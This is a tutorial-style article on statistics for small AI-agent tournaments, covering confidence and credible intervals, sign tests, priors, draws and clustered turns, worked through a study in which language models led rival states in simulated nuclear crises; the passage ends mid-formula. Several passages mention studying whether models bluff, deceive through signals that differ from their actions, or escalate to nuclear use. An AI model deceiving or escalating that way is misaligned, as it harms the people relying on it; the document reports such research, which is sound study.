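# Statistical inference for small head-to-head tournaments between AI agents

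## What is a small tournament between AI agents, and what can it measure?

A head-to-head tournament sets AI agents against one another in a series of contests and counts who wins. An agent is an AI model together with the prompt, tools and software through which it acts. The model is usually a large language model, which learns from text and produces it. The software gives the model the state of play and turns its reply into a move. A game is one complete contest, which can be chess, a price negotiation or a simulated war. Researchers hold these tournaments to find out which agent wins more, and also whether agents bluff, keep agreements or escalate when they have something to win.

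Many of these tournaments contain a few dozen games or fewer, and rankings can be unreliable even with a few hundred. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) analysed 17,400 games that the chess program Stockfish played against itself at limited strength, to see which opening moves score best. The top-ranked openings changed readily, and the paper recommends treating a leaderboard built from a few hundred games as "a noisy estimate, not a stable hierarchy".

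### The usual forms, and why they stay small

In a round robin, every agent plays every other. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n agents, so ten agents make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) describes a round robin among 20 players at five board games, with three repetitions. That came to 2,850 games in total, but only three games of chess between any two players.

A knockout drops the loser of each game, so twenty agents need only 19 games to produce a winner. *ArenaRL* (2026) compared several formats for ranking outputs, in groups of eight, while training an agent. Training on the rankings from a seeded knockout (one that uses a preliminary ranking to keep the likely winners apart at first) led to an average win rate of 32.5 percent, against 32.9 percent for a full round robin. So a knockout can pick out good answers with few games. It measures the agents themselves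 less well, because an entrant that loses its first game has a record of only that game, against whichever opponent the draw supplied. Some organisers use both formats. SSCAIT, a contest for programs that play the video game StarCraft, ran a round robin and then a knockout, and the developer who keeps the web page *tournament history* counted only the round-robin phase when tallying results.

In self-play, an agent plays a copy of itself. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) had each of five models play itself and every other model, with ten tournaments per pair. A self-play game cannot show which of two agents is stronger, since the same agent both wins and loses. Self-play is still useful for studying behaviour and for checking how much the result depends on the seat, meaning an agent's side, role or turn order.

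An agent's seat can greatly affect its chance of winning. In Four in a Row, the first player can force a win, as Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*. The standard remedy is to play each game twice, swapping the seats but keeping the same random seed, the number that fixes the shuffle or the starting position. *GENSTRAT* (2026) used 20,206 such pairs of deals among twelve models. Most studies can't run that many. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) balanced the seats in 480 three-player matches, but these were spread across ten board games and twelve participants, so each participant appeared only 12 times in each board game.

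The obvious reason to keep a tournament small is cost, which depends heavily on how long each game takes. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) collected almost 32,000 decisions from seven round robins of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where each decision is only a choice between cooperating and defecting. By contrast, for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had models conduct simulated nuclear crises, and 21 games produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, or roughly 37,000 words per game.

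Models also change quickly. Plomecka and colleagues, who run a standing game arena at Google DeepMind and the competition platform Kaggle, warn that a one-time benchmark becomes outdated as models, prompts and game software change. A researcher who spends a year on a thousand games may get a precise estimate for an agent that nobody uses any more.

### Strength, disposition and the estimand

Strength is how likely an agent is to win against stated opponents under stated rules. Disposition is how likely it is to act in a certain way, such as deceiving or escalating, when it has the opportunity. An agent can be high on one and low on the other. For example, a habitual bluffer may lose most of its games.

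Strength and dispositions also require different counts. A game between two agents yields one result that bears on strength, however long it lasts, but it may offer forty opportunities to deceive, or none. An agent that never made a promise has not shown that it keeps promises, so a study of dispositions has to count the opportunities as well as the acts.

For either quantity, the observed record is only a means to an end. "Eight wins, four losses" is a fact about twelve games that are over. What people want to know is something more general, and statisticians call the exact quantity that a study tries to learn its estimand. To state it for a tournament one has to name the agents, the opponents, the rules and the conditions, a condition being any feature of the setting that the experimenter varies, such as a deadline. The general form for strength is a weighted average:

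S(i) = Σ w(j, c) × p(i, j, c)

Here p(i, j, c) is the probability that agent i beats opponent j in condition c, and the weights w(j, c), which add up to one, express how much each opponent and condition counts. No choice of weights is neutral. Someone who wants to know how an agent fares in short, urgent contests should give long, leisurely ones no weight. A raw win rate is also weighted, by whatever mixture of opponents and conditions the schedule happened to contain.

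Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, examines the same problem for public leaderboards. Two coding agents had success rates of 79.2 and 78.8 percent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a test drawn from real software repositories. The raw rates show which agent solved more of those tasks. Researchers can use the same data to answer a different question by giving every repository equal weight. Huang also stresses that the test applies to a whole configuration, including the prompts, tools, stopping rule and budget. To reach a conclusion about the model alone, a study would need several models in each software setup and several setups for each model, and few tournaments have either.

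Prompts are the part of the configuration that readers most easily forget. *Position* (2025), which argues for grounding AI evaluation in a theory of capability, tested seven small open models on rephrased benchmark questions. Performance typically deviated by 10 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model and the task. Larger models may well be less sensitive to rephrasing, but a tournament that uses one set of prompts can't show whether they are.

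Whoever runs a tournament also has to decide whether the result should cover only the scenarios played or all scenarios of that kind. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, makes a similar distinction between benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed set of questions in a test) and generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of questions like them). Two models can differ significantly on the first but not the second, because estimating the second adds uncertainty from sampling the questions. Likewise, a tournament played on seven crisis scenarios allows a more precise comparison of the agents on those seven than on crises of that kind in general.

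### Ten tosses of a coin

To introduce the statistical vocabulary, suppose someone decides to toss a coin ten times and gets eight heads. The record is 8–2. The estimand is the coin's long-run chance of heads, p.

Sampling error is the difference between the observed share of heads and p that arises only because the number of tosses is limited. A fair coin gives exactly five heads in ten tosses only about a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, the observed share differs from p even though the coin is fair and the tosses were counted correctly.

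A p-value (unrelated to the p above) measures how well the data fit a hypothesis. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation, including the hypothesis, were correct. If the hypothesis is that the coin is fair, the p-value for an 8–2 result is the probability of getting at least eight heads or at least eight tails in ten flips, which is 112/1,024, or about 0.11. Many researchers call a result significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less, so they would not call this one significant.

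The p-value of 0.11 was calculated by assuming that the coin is fair, so it is not the probability that the coin is fair. Nor does it show that the coin is fair, since many biased coins would fit these ten tosses better. Greenland and colleagues stress that a large p-value often means only that the data cannot distinguish among many competing hypotheses.

A confidence interval is the set of values of p that the data do not rule out. To find it, we test every possible value from 0 to 100 percent and keep those that the test does not reject at the 0.05 level. For eight heads in ten, one standard version of this procedure gives an interval from about 44 to 97 percent. The "95 percent" in "95 percent confidence interval" means that over many repeated studies, 95 percent of the intervals produced by the procedure should contain the true value. The share that actually do is the procedure's coverage.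 *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found that a high proportion of respondents overstate their certainty by saying that a particular interval has a 95 percent chance of being right.

The likelihood of a value of p is the probability of the observed data if that value were true. For a fair coin, the probability of exactly eight heads in ten is 0.044. For a trick coin that lands heads 75 percent of the time, it is 0.28. These numbers are informative mainly as a ratio, which shows that the data are about 6.4 times as probable with the trick coin as with the fair one. The likelihood curve over all possible values of p peaks at 80 percent, the observed share of heads. The textbook chapter *Likelihoods* points out that with ten heads out of ten, the peak is at the edge of the graph. The same happens when an agent has won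 every game.

Finding the probability that this is the trick coin also requires a prior, the probability before seeing the data. Suppose the coin came from a bag of nine fair coins and one trick coin. The prior odds that it is the trick coin are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 6.4 gives odds of about 0.7 to 1, so the posterior, the probability after seeing the data, is about 42 percent. Even after eight heads in ten, the coin is more likely to be fair. Someone who doesn't know where the coin came from might start from a prior that treats every value of p as equally probable. The posterior then puts 95 percent of its probability between about 48 and 94 percent, a range called a credible interval. Someone who accepts the prior can say that p has a 95 percent probability of lying in this range, which people wrongly say about confidence intervals.

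A series of games between two agents resembles a series of coin tosses, with p as the first agent's chance of winning, if that chance stays the same from game to game and no game influences another. The first assumption is doubtful when a tournament varies the scenario and the seat.

### Payne's tournament of simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published the results of *AI Arms and Influence* on 17 February 2026. It is a good worked example because it is small, received wide attention and contains enough detail for outsiders to recompute results. The university's news item, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, presented it as a large-scale study, which is accurate if size is measured in words of transcript.

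The three models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 (the May 2025 version) and a preview release of Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. The total was 21 games (18 cross-model and 3 self-play) and 329 turns.

In every game two models lead rival nuclear powers. State Alpha has the better technology and the larger nuclear arsenal, while State Beta has the larger army. The prompts describe Alpha's president as cautious and deliberative, and Beta's premier as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk, so a model that behaves erratically as Beta's leader is partly following its prompt. Payne replies that each model played both sides over the tournament and kept its distinctive style in both roles. Every game had a designated aggressor, which won 10 of the 18 games between different models.

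In the three phases of each turn, the model assesses the situation, forecasts the opponent's next action, and makes a decision. The decision consists of a public signal of what the model intends to do and a private choice of what it does. The signal and the action can differ, which lets Payne study deception. Both sides move simultaneously, so neither knows the other's current choice when it decides.

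The models choose from a ladder of 30 options, which Payne adapted from the work of the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Eight are concessions, one is a return to the starting position, eleven are diplomatic, economic or conventional military steps, and ten are nuclear, from announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration to an all-out strike. Each option has a numerical value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, but the models see only verbal descriptions. The side that escalates further generally gains "territory". Random accidents occasionally push a nuclear-level action higher than the model chose. A side wins outright if it takes a five-point lead. Otherwise, the side that is ahead when the turns run out wins.

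Three of the seven scenarios are open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. One is a test of an alliance, and two are versions of a crisis between a rising and a declining power. The other four scenarios have deadlines of 12 to 20 turns and concern a race for minerals, the fear of a first strike, the survival of a regime and a military standoff. Payne acknowledges that the effect of time pressure can't be fully separated from the effect of the rest of the story, because the scenario determines the deadline.

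The head-to-head results follow, with the first-named model's wins first.

| Pairing | Open-ended | Deadline | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 – Gemini 3 Flash | 3–0 | 2–1 | 5–1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 – GPT-5.2 | 3–0 | 0–3 | 3–3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash – GPT-5.2 | 1–0 | 2–3 | 3–3 |

Adding these up by model gives the overall records, as wins and losses.

| Model | Open-ended | Deadline | All games | Win rate |
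|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 | 33% |

Only the 18 cross-model games appear here, and they provide all of the tournament's information about relative strength. The paper doesn't always make this clear. It describes the win rates as covering "all 21 games", although each model's record adds up to twelve games, and a passage in the appendix gives Claude's open-ended record as 7–0. The seventh win probably came from Claude playing itself.

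The schedule is also unbalanced. Claude played each of its rivals three times in open-ended games and three times under a deadline. Gemini and GPT-5.2 played each other once in an open-ended game and five times under a deadline, so each played eight of its twelve games under a deadline, while Claude played six.

This affects what the win rates estimate. One reasonable estimand gives every combination of opponent and condition equal weight. Under that weighting, Claude's win rate stays at 67 percent, GPT-5.2's drops from 50 to 40 percent, and Gemini's rises from 33 to 43 percent, so GPT-5.2 and Gemini swap second and third place. Payne does not report these reweighted figures, but they can be calculated from the first table. The reversal depends entirely on giving a quarter of the weight to the single open-ended game between Gemini and GPT-5.2, which is not a good reason to prefer the new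 order. But the original order also depends on weights, and nobody chose those for their relevance to any particular question.

Public accounts of the results left out most of this background. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) named Claude as the most successful model, with a 67 percent win rate. Payne's paper also describes "a clear performance hierarchy", but the study was not mainly about who won. In the essay *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne explains that the aim was to understand why the models decided as they did. In the paper's more guarded limitations section, Payne writes that 21 games were enough to identify major patterns "but not to establish robust statistical confidence for all findings", that the scenarios are a small sample of possible crises, and that newer versions would soon replace the models.

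## How uncertain is a win rate after a handful of games?

Claude Sonnet 4 won eight of its twelve games against the other two models in Payne's tournament. In another twelve games against them under the same rules, it might well have won six or ten. An interval around the win rate expresses this uncertainty. There are several formulas for the interval, which give similar results after a thousand games but can give very different ones after six. All of them assume that the games are independent and that the agent has the same chance of winning each one. If games resemble one another, the real uncertainty is usually larger than the interval shows.

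### Four intervals

Suppose an agent wins x of n games. Its observed win rate is p̂ = x/n, and p is its true chance of winning.

The best-known interval is the Wald interval. It relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The standard deviation of p̂ from one set of n games to the next is √(p(1 − p)/n). Nobody knows p, so the Wald interval puts p̂ in its place:

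p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The square root is the standard error, and 95 percent of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. For an 8–4 record, the standard error is 13.6 percentage points and the interval runs from 40 to 93 percent. But if the agent wins every game, 1 − p̂ is zero and so is the standard error. After six straight wins, the interval would run from 100 percent to 100 percent, wrongly implying that the agent can never lose.

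The Wilson score interval avoids this by keeping p in the standard error. It contains every value of p that satisfies

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² × p(1 − p)/n, with z = 1.96.

This is a quadratic inequality in p, and solving it gives the two ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The centre of the interval lies closer to 50 percent than p̂ does, roughly where p̂ would be if the agent had played four more games and won two of them. If the agent wins every game, the lower end simplifies to n/(n + z²), which for six games is 6/9.84, or 61 percent.

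The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal curve. Its lower end is the value of p at which x or more wins would happen 2.5 percent of the time, and its upper end is the value at which x or fewer would. If an agent wins all n games, the lower end is 0.025^(1/n), which mirrors a formula in *Scoring What Matters* (2026) for an event that never occurred in n trials. The interval guarantees at least 95 percent coverage whatever the true p, but it is wider as a result.

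The fourth interval is Bayesian. With a uniform prior, which treats every value of p as equally probable, the posterior after x wins in n games is a Beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x + 1. Cutting 2.5 percent of the probability from each end leaves a 95 percent credible interval. The posterior mean is (x + 1)/(n + 2), which is the win rate after adding one win and one loss to the record.

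The table applies all four to Claude's records in Payne's tournament: 8–4 overall, 5–1 against Gemini, 6–0 in open-ended games, and 3–0 in open-ended games against each rival.

| Record | Win rate | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Beta, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–4 | 67% | 40–93% | 39–86% | 35–90% | 39–86% |
| 5–1 | 83% | 54–113% | 44–97% | 36–99.6% | 42–96% |
| 6–0 | 100% | 100–100% | 61–100% | 54–100% | 59–99.6% |
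| 3–0 | 100% | 100–100% | 44–100% | 29–100% | 40–99.4% |

Two of the Wald intervals have zero width, and a third extends to an impossible 113 percent. The Beta interval also behaves slightly oddly after a sweep, excluding 100 percent, the value that fits the data best, because it trims equal probability from both ends.

For the 5–1 record, the conclusion depends on the choice of interval. The Wald interval lies entirely above 50 percent, which would lead a researcher to conclude that Claude is stronger than Gemini, but the other three intervals include 50 percent. They also include it for the overall record of 8–4, so the most successful model in the tournament may have been no better than even against this mix of opponents and scenarios. These three intervals exclude 50 percent only for the 6–0 record, and even that record is compatible with a true win rate of about 60 percent.

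### How often do the intervals contain the true rate?

Suppose two equally strong agents play twelve games. A 9–3 result in either direction is not unusual, but the 95 percent Wald interval for the winner's win rate then starts at 50.5 percent and misses the true value of 50 percent. Across all possible results, the Wald interval contains the true value only 85 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for the Wilson interval.

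Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured coverage more broadly by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 100 percent. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 results), and they repeated the whole simulation five times. Since they knew the true rates, they could count how often each kind of interval contained them.

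Wald intervals fell well short of 95 percent coverage in small samples, and even with 100 results they covered the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. Some of this shortfall occurs because the interval collapses to a single point after a sweep. When true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, every number of wins is equally likely, so sweeps are 2 of the 4 possible results of three games and 2 of the 101 possible results of a hundred games. With a hundred games, the intervals miss the true rate 7.5 percent of the time, and sweeps account for about 2 of those 7.5 percentage points.

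The bootstrap also did badly. This popular method draws thousands of new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and measures how much their averages vary. With a 6–0 record, every new sample is also 6–0, so their averages don't vary at all. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports similar simulations, in which the bootstrap's coverage was 69 percent with 15 results and 91 percent with 100, while the Wilson interval's stayed between about 95 and 96 percent. On data from real evaluations, the bootstrap did better, with about 86 percent coverage at 15 results, still well short of 95 percent.

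In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the Wilson and Beta intervals performed well at all four sizes, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. The simulations favored the Beta interval, however, because they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes as its prior, which guarantees 95 percent coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore reran the test with true rates concentrated around 50, 83 or 17 percent, and again with fixed rates of 50, 80 and 95 percent. With the concentrated rates, the mismatched prior tended to make the Beta intervals too wide, but this problem shrank fairly quickly as the data grew. For a small tournament, this error is much safer than the Wald interval's.

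The Wilson interval isn't perfect either. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that its coverage dropped to 0.89 at worst, with 11 results and a true rate of 95 percent. The paper favours the Agresti–Coull interval, which puts a Wald-style margin around the Wilson centre. Its coverage never fell below 0.925, but its upper end for a 6–0 record is 105 percent.

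*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for agents that operate computers, but its description of the coverage as near-nominal with as few as three runs is too generous. An agent with a true win rate of 94 percent will lose exactly one of three games about 16 percent of the time. The 95 percent Wilson interval for a 2–1 record ends just below 94 percent, so it misses the true rate, and coverage is only 83 percent. With any ordinary interval, coverage jumps as the true win rate changes, because three games have only four possible results.

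In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) described the Wald interval's coverage as chaotic and called the common textbook rules about when it is safe "misleading and defective". For small samples, they recommended the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a Jeffreys prior. That is still good advice for a tournament of a few dozen games, though the Clopper–Pearson interval is the right choice when a claim needs guaranteed coverage.

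### The case for normal-theory error bars

Many AI evaluations use the normal approximation anyway, and Miller (2024) made an influential argument for it in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. At the time, most evaluations reported scores without error bars and put the highest in bold. Miller wanted developers to treat evaluations as experiments, and proposed computing the standard error from the central limit theorem, printing it in brackets beneath each score, and multiplying it by 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. Miller considered bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimate is complicated.

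The proposal was meant for question-and-answer tests, which are often large. In one worked example, Miller calculated that a test needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two models, and suggested that new tests contain at least 1,000. With 1,000 questions, the choice of interval hardly matters. If a model answers 667 correctly, the endpoints of the Wald and Wilson intervals differ by less than 0.1 percentage points.

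So the two papers don't disagree about six games, since Miller's justification requires a large number of questions and Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for tests with thousands. The papers do disagree about the default method. Bowyer and colleagues argue that the alternatives to the normal approximation are just as easy to apply, perform no worse on large samples and do much better on small ones. They decline to name a sample size above which the normal approximation is safe, because it depends on the case and is hard to know in advance. The extra computation is trivial, as their slowest Bayesian method took 200 milliseconds. Their argument seems right, and it is compatible with the rest of Miller's advice.

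Error bars on published charts may not show a 95 percent interval at all. According to the blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, AI developers who plot error bars nearly always show one standard error on each side. For Claude's 8–4 record, that bar would run from 53 to 80 percent, and a reader could easily take it as evidence that Claude wins more than half its games.

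### Comparing two agents

When two agents play each other, one's win is the other's loss, so a single proportion describes the series. Two proportions apply when the agents have each faced a common opponent or attempted the same tasks. Comparing Claude's 8–4 with Gemini's 4–8 as if they were separate samples would be a mistake, because both records include the six games between the two models.

Claude's 5–1 and GPT-5.2's 3–3 against Gemini come from separate games. Ignoring the different mixes of scenarios in the two series, the win rates differ by 33 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of −17 to +83 points under the normal approximation. The Bayesian method draws many values from each agent's posterior and subtracts them in pairs. The middle 95 percent of the differences is a credible interval, and the share above zero, here 87 percent, is the probability that Claude has the higher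 true win rate.

In simulations of this kind of comparison, Bowyer and colleagues found that normal-theory intervals again had coverage far below their target when samples were small. They also tested intervals from Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two proportions. These intervals estimate the odds ratio, which is one agent's odds of success divided by the other's. They guarantee coverage but are very conservative. With three results per system, 43.5 percent of them were infinitely wide, and with ten results, 17 percent were. The Bayesian intervals had good coverage at every sample size.

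In a further set of simulations, both systems attempted the same questions, so a hard question tended to hurt both. The non-Bayesian methods again fell well short at small sample sizes, although the paired normal-theory interval did about as well as the Bayesian one when the two true rates were equal. A tournament has this paired structure if each agent gets the same scenarios and seeds against the same opponent.

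### A p-value of 0.22 and a probability of 94 percent

Researchers often only want to know whether one agent is stronger than another. The exact sign test uses the earlier coin calculation to test the hypothesis that both agents are equally likely to win each game. Under this hypothesis, six games have 64 equally likely sequences of results. The first agent wins at least five games in seven of these sequences and at most one game in another seven, so the two-sided p-value for a 5–1 record is 14/64, or about 0.22.

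With a uniform prior, the same record gives a 94 percent posterior probability that the true win rate exceeds one half. The table shows both figures for each of Claude's records.

| Record | Two-sided p-value | Probability that p exceeds one half |
|---|---|---|
| 8–4 | 0.39 | 87% |
| 5–1 | 0.22 | 94% |
| 6–0 | 0.03 | 99% |
| 3–0 | 0.25 | 94% |

The 94 percent and the 0.22 are compatible because they come from closely related calculations. The posterior probability that Claude is the weaker side against Gemini is 6.25 percent, or 4/64, and the one-sided p-value is 7/64. They differ because six of the 64 possible sequences are 5–1 in Claude's favour, and the p-value includes all six, while the posterior with a uniform prior in effect includes half of them. Doubling 7/64, to allow for an equally lopsided result in Gemini's favour, gives 0.22.

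The p-value is calculated by assuming that the two agents are exactly equal, whereas the posterior probability is the probability that a given agent is stronger. A uniform prior gives exact equality zero probability. Neither number measures how much stronger the better agent is.

Under the sign test, a 5–0 sweep has a p-value of 0.06, so no result from five or fewer games can reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

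### How much the prior matters

With six games, the prior matters a lot. The smallest change is to replace the uniform prior with the Jeffreys prior, a Beta distribution with both parameters set to one half, which puts more weight near 0 and 100 percent. Brown and colleagues recommended this Bayesian alternative, and *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) describes both it and the Wilson interval as working well for small samples. For a 5–1 result, it moves the credible interval from 42–96 percent to 44–98 percent and the probability that Claude is stronger from 94 to 95 percent.

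A sceptic who expects competing models to be fairly evenly matched might use a Beta prior with both parameters equal to ten, which puts 95 percent of its probability between 29 and 71 percent. With this prior, the credible interval after a 5–1 record is 39–76 percent, and the probability that Claude is stronger drops to 79 percent. The prior is equivalent to adding eighteen games, split nine–nine, to a uniform prior, so it has more influence than the six real games. The posterior mean is 58 percent, compared with 75 percent under the uniform prior. After a 500–100 record, the two means would be 82 and 83 percent.

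A more radical sceptic might give a 50 percent probability to exact equality and spread the rest evenly over all other values. The probability of a 5–1 record is 9.4 percent if the agents are equal and 14.3 percent, on average, if they are not. The record is therefore weak evidence against equality, lowering its probability from 50 to 40 percent. The probability that Claude is stronger is then 57 percent. Two different models are unlikely to be exactly equal, but the example shows how much the original 94 percent depended on the prior.

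Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors so that the benchmark results alone determine the error bars. They note that a more informative prior can tighten the intervals, but that researchers rarely have reliable information to build one and may introduce bias if they guess. Yet a uniform prior isn't neutral in every sense, because it gives a 20 percent probability to win rates below 10 or above 90 percent, which is a strange expectation for two leading models in a complicated game. Researchers with only a few games can reasonably report the posterior under both a uniform and a sceptical prior, and treat a conclusion about the agents as not yet established if it holds under only one of them.

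### What draws do to a win rate

All the methods so far assume that every game has a winner. This was true in Payne's tournament because the side that was ahead when the turns ran out won. Payne reports that 86 percent of the games ended in a knockout, so this rule decided three of the 21 (or two, according to a table in the paper). In those games a narrow lead counted as much as a decisive victory. *RuleSmith* (2026), which had language models play a small strategy game against each other to test the game's balance, also used a score to settle unfinished games. Only two of the 300 games in one set, and none of the 500 in another, ended in a draw.

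When draws are common, the win rate depends on how one scores them. Suppose one agent has eight wins and four losses, and another has five wins, six draws and one loss.

| Scoring rule | 8 wins, 4 losses | 5 wins, 6 draws, 1 loss |
|---|---|---|
| A draw is not a win | 67% | 42% |
| A draw is half a win | 67% | 67% |
| Draws do not count | 67% | 83% |

The first rule estimates how often the agent wins outright. The second estimates its average score, as in chess tournaments. The third estimates how often it wins when a game has a winner, which is equivalent to replaying drawn games until one side wins. *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (Edwards, 2025) notes that chess players in the early nineteenth century replayed draws this way.

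Edwards objects that ignoring draws discards information, because many draws between two players suggest that they are close in strength. Edwards compares a record of 48 wins and 24 losses with one of 32 wins, 8 losses and 32 draws. If a draw counts as half a win, the first player scores 48 points out of 72 in both. But Davidson's well-known model for games with draws estimates the ratio of the players' strengths from wins and losses alone, which gives 2 for the first record and 4 for the second. Edwards prefers to estimate strengths first, counting draws as half-wins, and then estimate how often the players draw.

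Whether draws matter depends partly on the question. They carry no information about which agent wins more often than it loses. The sign test leaves them out, so the p-value for five wins and one loss is 0.22 however many games are drawn. Draws matter a great deal when estimating how large the advantage is, because an agent that draws half its games gains less from being stronger.

Counting draws as half-wins also changes the standard error, because the formula √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) applies only when each result is 0 or 1. With six draws in twelve games, the results vary less, and the standard error is about 9 percentage points rather than the 14 the formula gives. Miller found that a technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used this formula for fractional scores, which tended to make its error bars too wide.

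There is some evidence that a draw between two AI models is not a sign that they are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied public arenas where people compare two models' answers to the same query and declare a tie 30 to 40 percent of the time. Four rating systems predicted later results about 0.5 to 3 percent better, in relative terms, when they ignored ties instead of moving the two models' ratings closer together. Ties were 37 percent more likely on the easiest queries, but depended little on how close the models' ratings were.

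That conflicts with Edwards's intuition, but draws can mean different things in the two settings. A tie in an arena often means that the question was too easy to separate the models. A draw in a strategy game may mean that the sides were well matched, the turn limit was too short, or neither agent knew how to finish a winning position. Tournament organisers are best placed to know which, so they should choose the scoring rule before the first game and publish wins, draws and losses separately.

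## How many independent observations does a tournament contain?

A Wilson interval for twelve games assumes twelve independent results. It is often unclear how many independent results a tournament contains, because one can count games, turns or decisions. Payne's tournament had 21 games, 329 turns and 658 decisions, since both sides decide on every turn. An interval based on 658 decisions would be less than a fifth as wide as one based on 21 games, so the unit can affect the width far more than the formula does.

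### Why results resemble one another

A cluster is a group of observations that resemble each other because they share a game, scenario, seed or opponent. Turns within a game form a cluster almost by construction. In Payne's simulation, each turn starts with the territory and damaged forces left by earlier turns, so a side that is losing on turn 8 is usually still losing on turn 9. Each prompt also lists the opponent's signals and actions from the last five turns, and a serious betrayal can stay on record for ten turns or more.

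Counting such turns as separate evidence is called pseudoreplication. In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) tested for associations between measures of individual turns and labels for manipulative behaviour in 202 conversations between people and language models. With all the turns pooled, 65 associations were significant under a standard test, but only 35 remained so after a correction for dependence. The effect of the correction varies a lot between datasets. In three public collections of dialogue, it removed at most about 5 percent of the findings.

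Games in the same scenario also resemble each other because they share a story, a deadline and a set of incentives. Claude won all three of its open-ended games against GPT-5.2 and lost all three that had a deadline. Another open-ended game would probably have revealed less about Claude's overall strength than a game in a new setting.

The two seats in a self-play game are not independent either, because the model is reacting to itself. GPT-5.2's game against a copy of itself ran for the full 40 turns, so this one game out of thirteen supplied about 80 of the roughly 280 forecasts that Payne recorded for the model, more than a quarter of the total.

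### The design effect

Suppose a cluster contains m observations, each with variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum has m terms of σ² and m(m − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part outside the square brackets is the variance for independent observations. The part inside is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative.

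Payne's tournament has 329 turns, an average of 15.7 per game. If the correlation between turns in the same game is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 14.7 × 0.3, or 5.4, and the 329 turns provide about as much information as 61 independent ones. The 0.3 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Correlation within a game | Design effect | Effective number of turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 329 |
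| 0.1 | 2.5 | 133 |
| 0.3 | 5.4 | 61 |
| 0.6 | 9.8 | 34 |
| 1 | 15.7 | 21 |

Even 61 is probably too high, because the formula assumes games of equal length. When lengths vary, m should be the average game length weighted by number of turns, so that long games count more. If the standard deviation of game length were 60 percent of the mean, the effective number would fall to about 46.

Longer games would not help much. As m grows, the effective size of one cluster approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.3 a single game is worth at most about 3.3 independent turns. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 when models rated the same item ten times, so the ten ratings were worth between one and two independent ones.

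Measured correlations vary widely. *What a Shorter Contest Really Costs* (2026) estimated a correlation of 0.074 between trials within an esports contest, and even this small value makes thirty trials equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171, so the full set was equivalent to about 1,716 independent responses. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance decisions, questions built from the same rule had a correlation of about 0.9. After adjustment for the resulting design effect of about 40, the top three models were no longer statistically separable. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found almost no variance inflation in a public arena where people compare models, because users rarely repeated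 a prompt.

Because ρ is rarely known in advance, *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends treating the number of clusters as the main sample size for claims about new cases. In an analysis of turns, the clusters are games, so this means reporting 21 games first and 329 turns second.

### These scenarios, or scenarios of this kind?

Even the number of games can overstate the number of independent observations. Replaying Payne's seven scenarios would make an estimate for those seven more precise, but a claim about nuclear crises in general also depends on which seven were chosen.

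A simplified version of a formula from survey sampling covers both cases. Let a tournament draw R scenarios from a population of T and play V games in each. The variance of the average result is

(1 − R/T) × σ_b²/R + σ_w²/(R × V)

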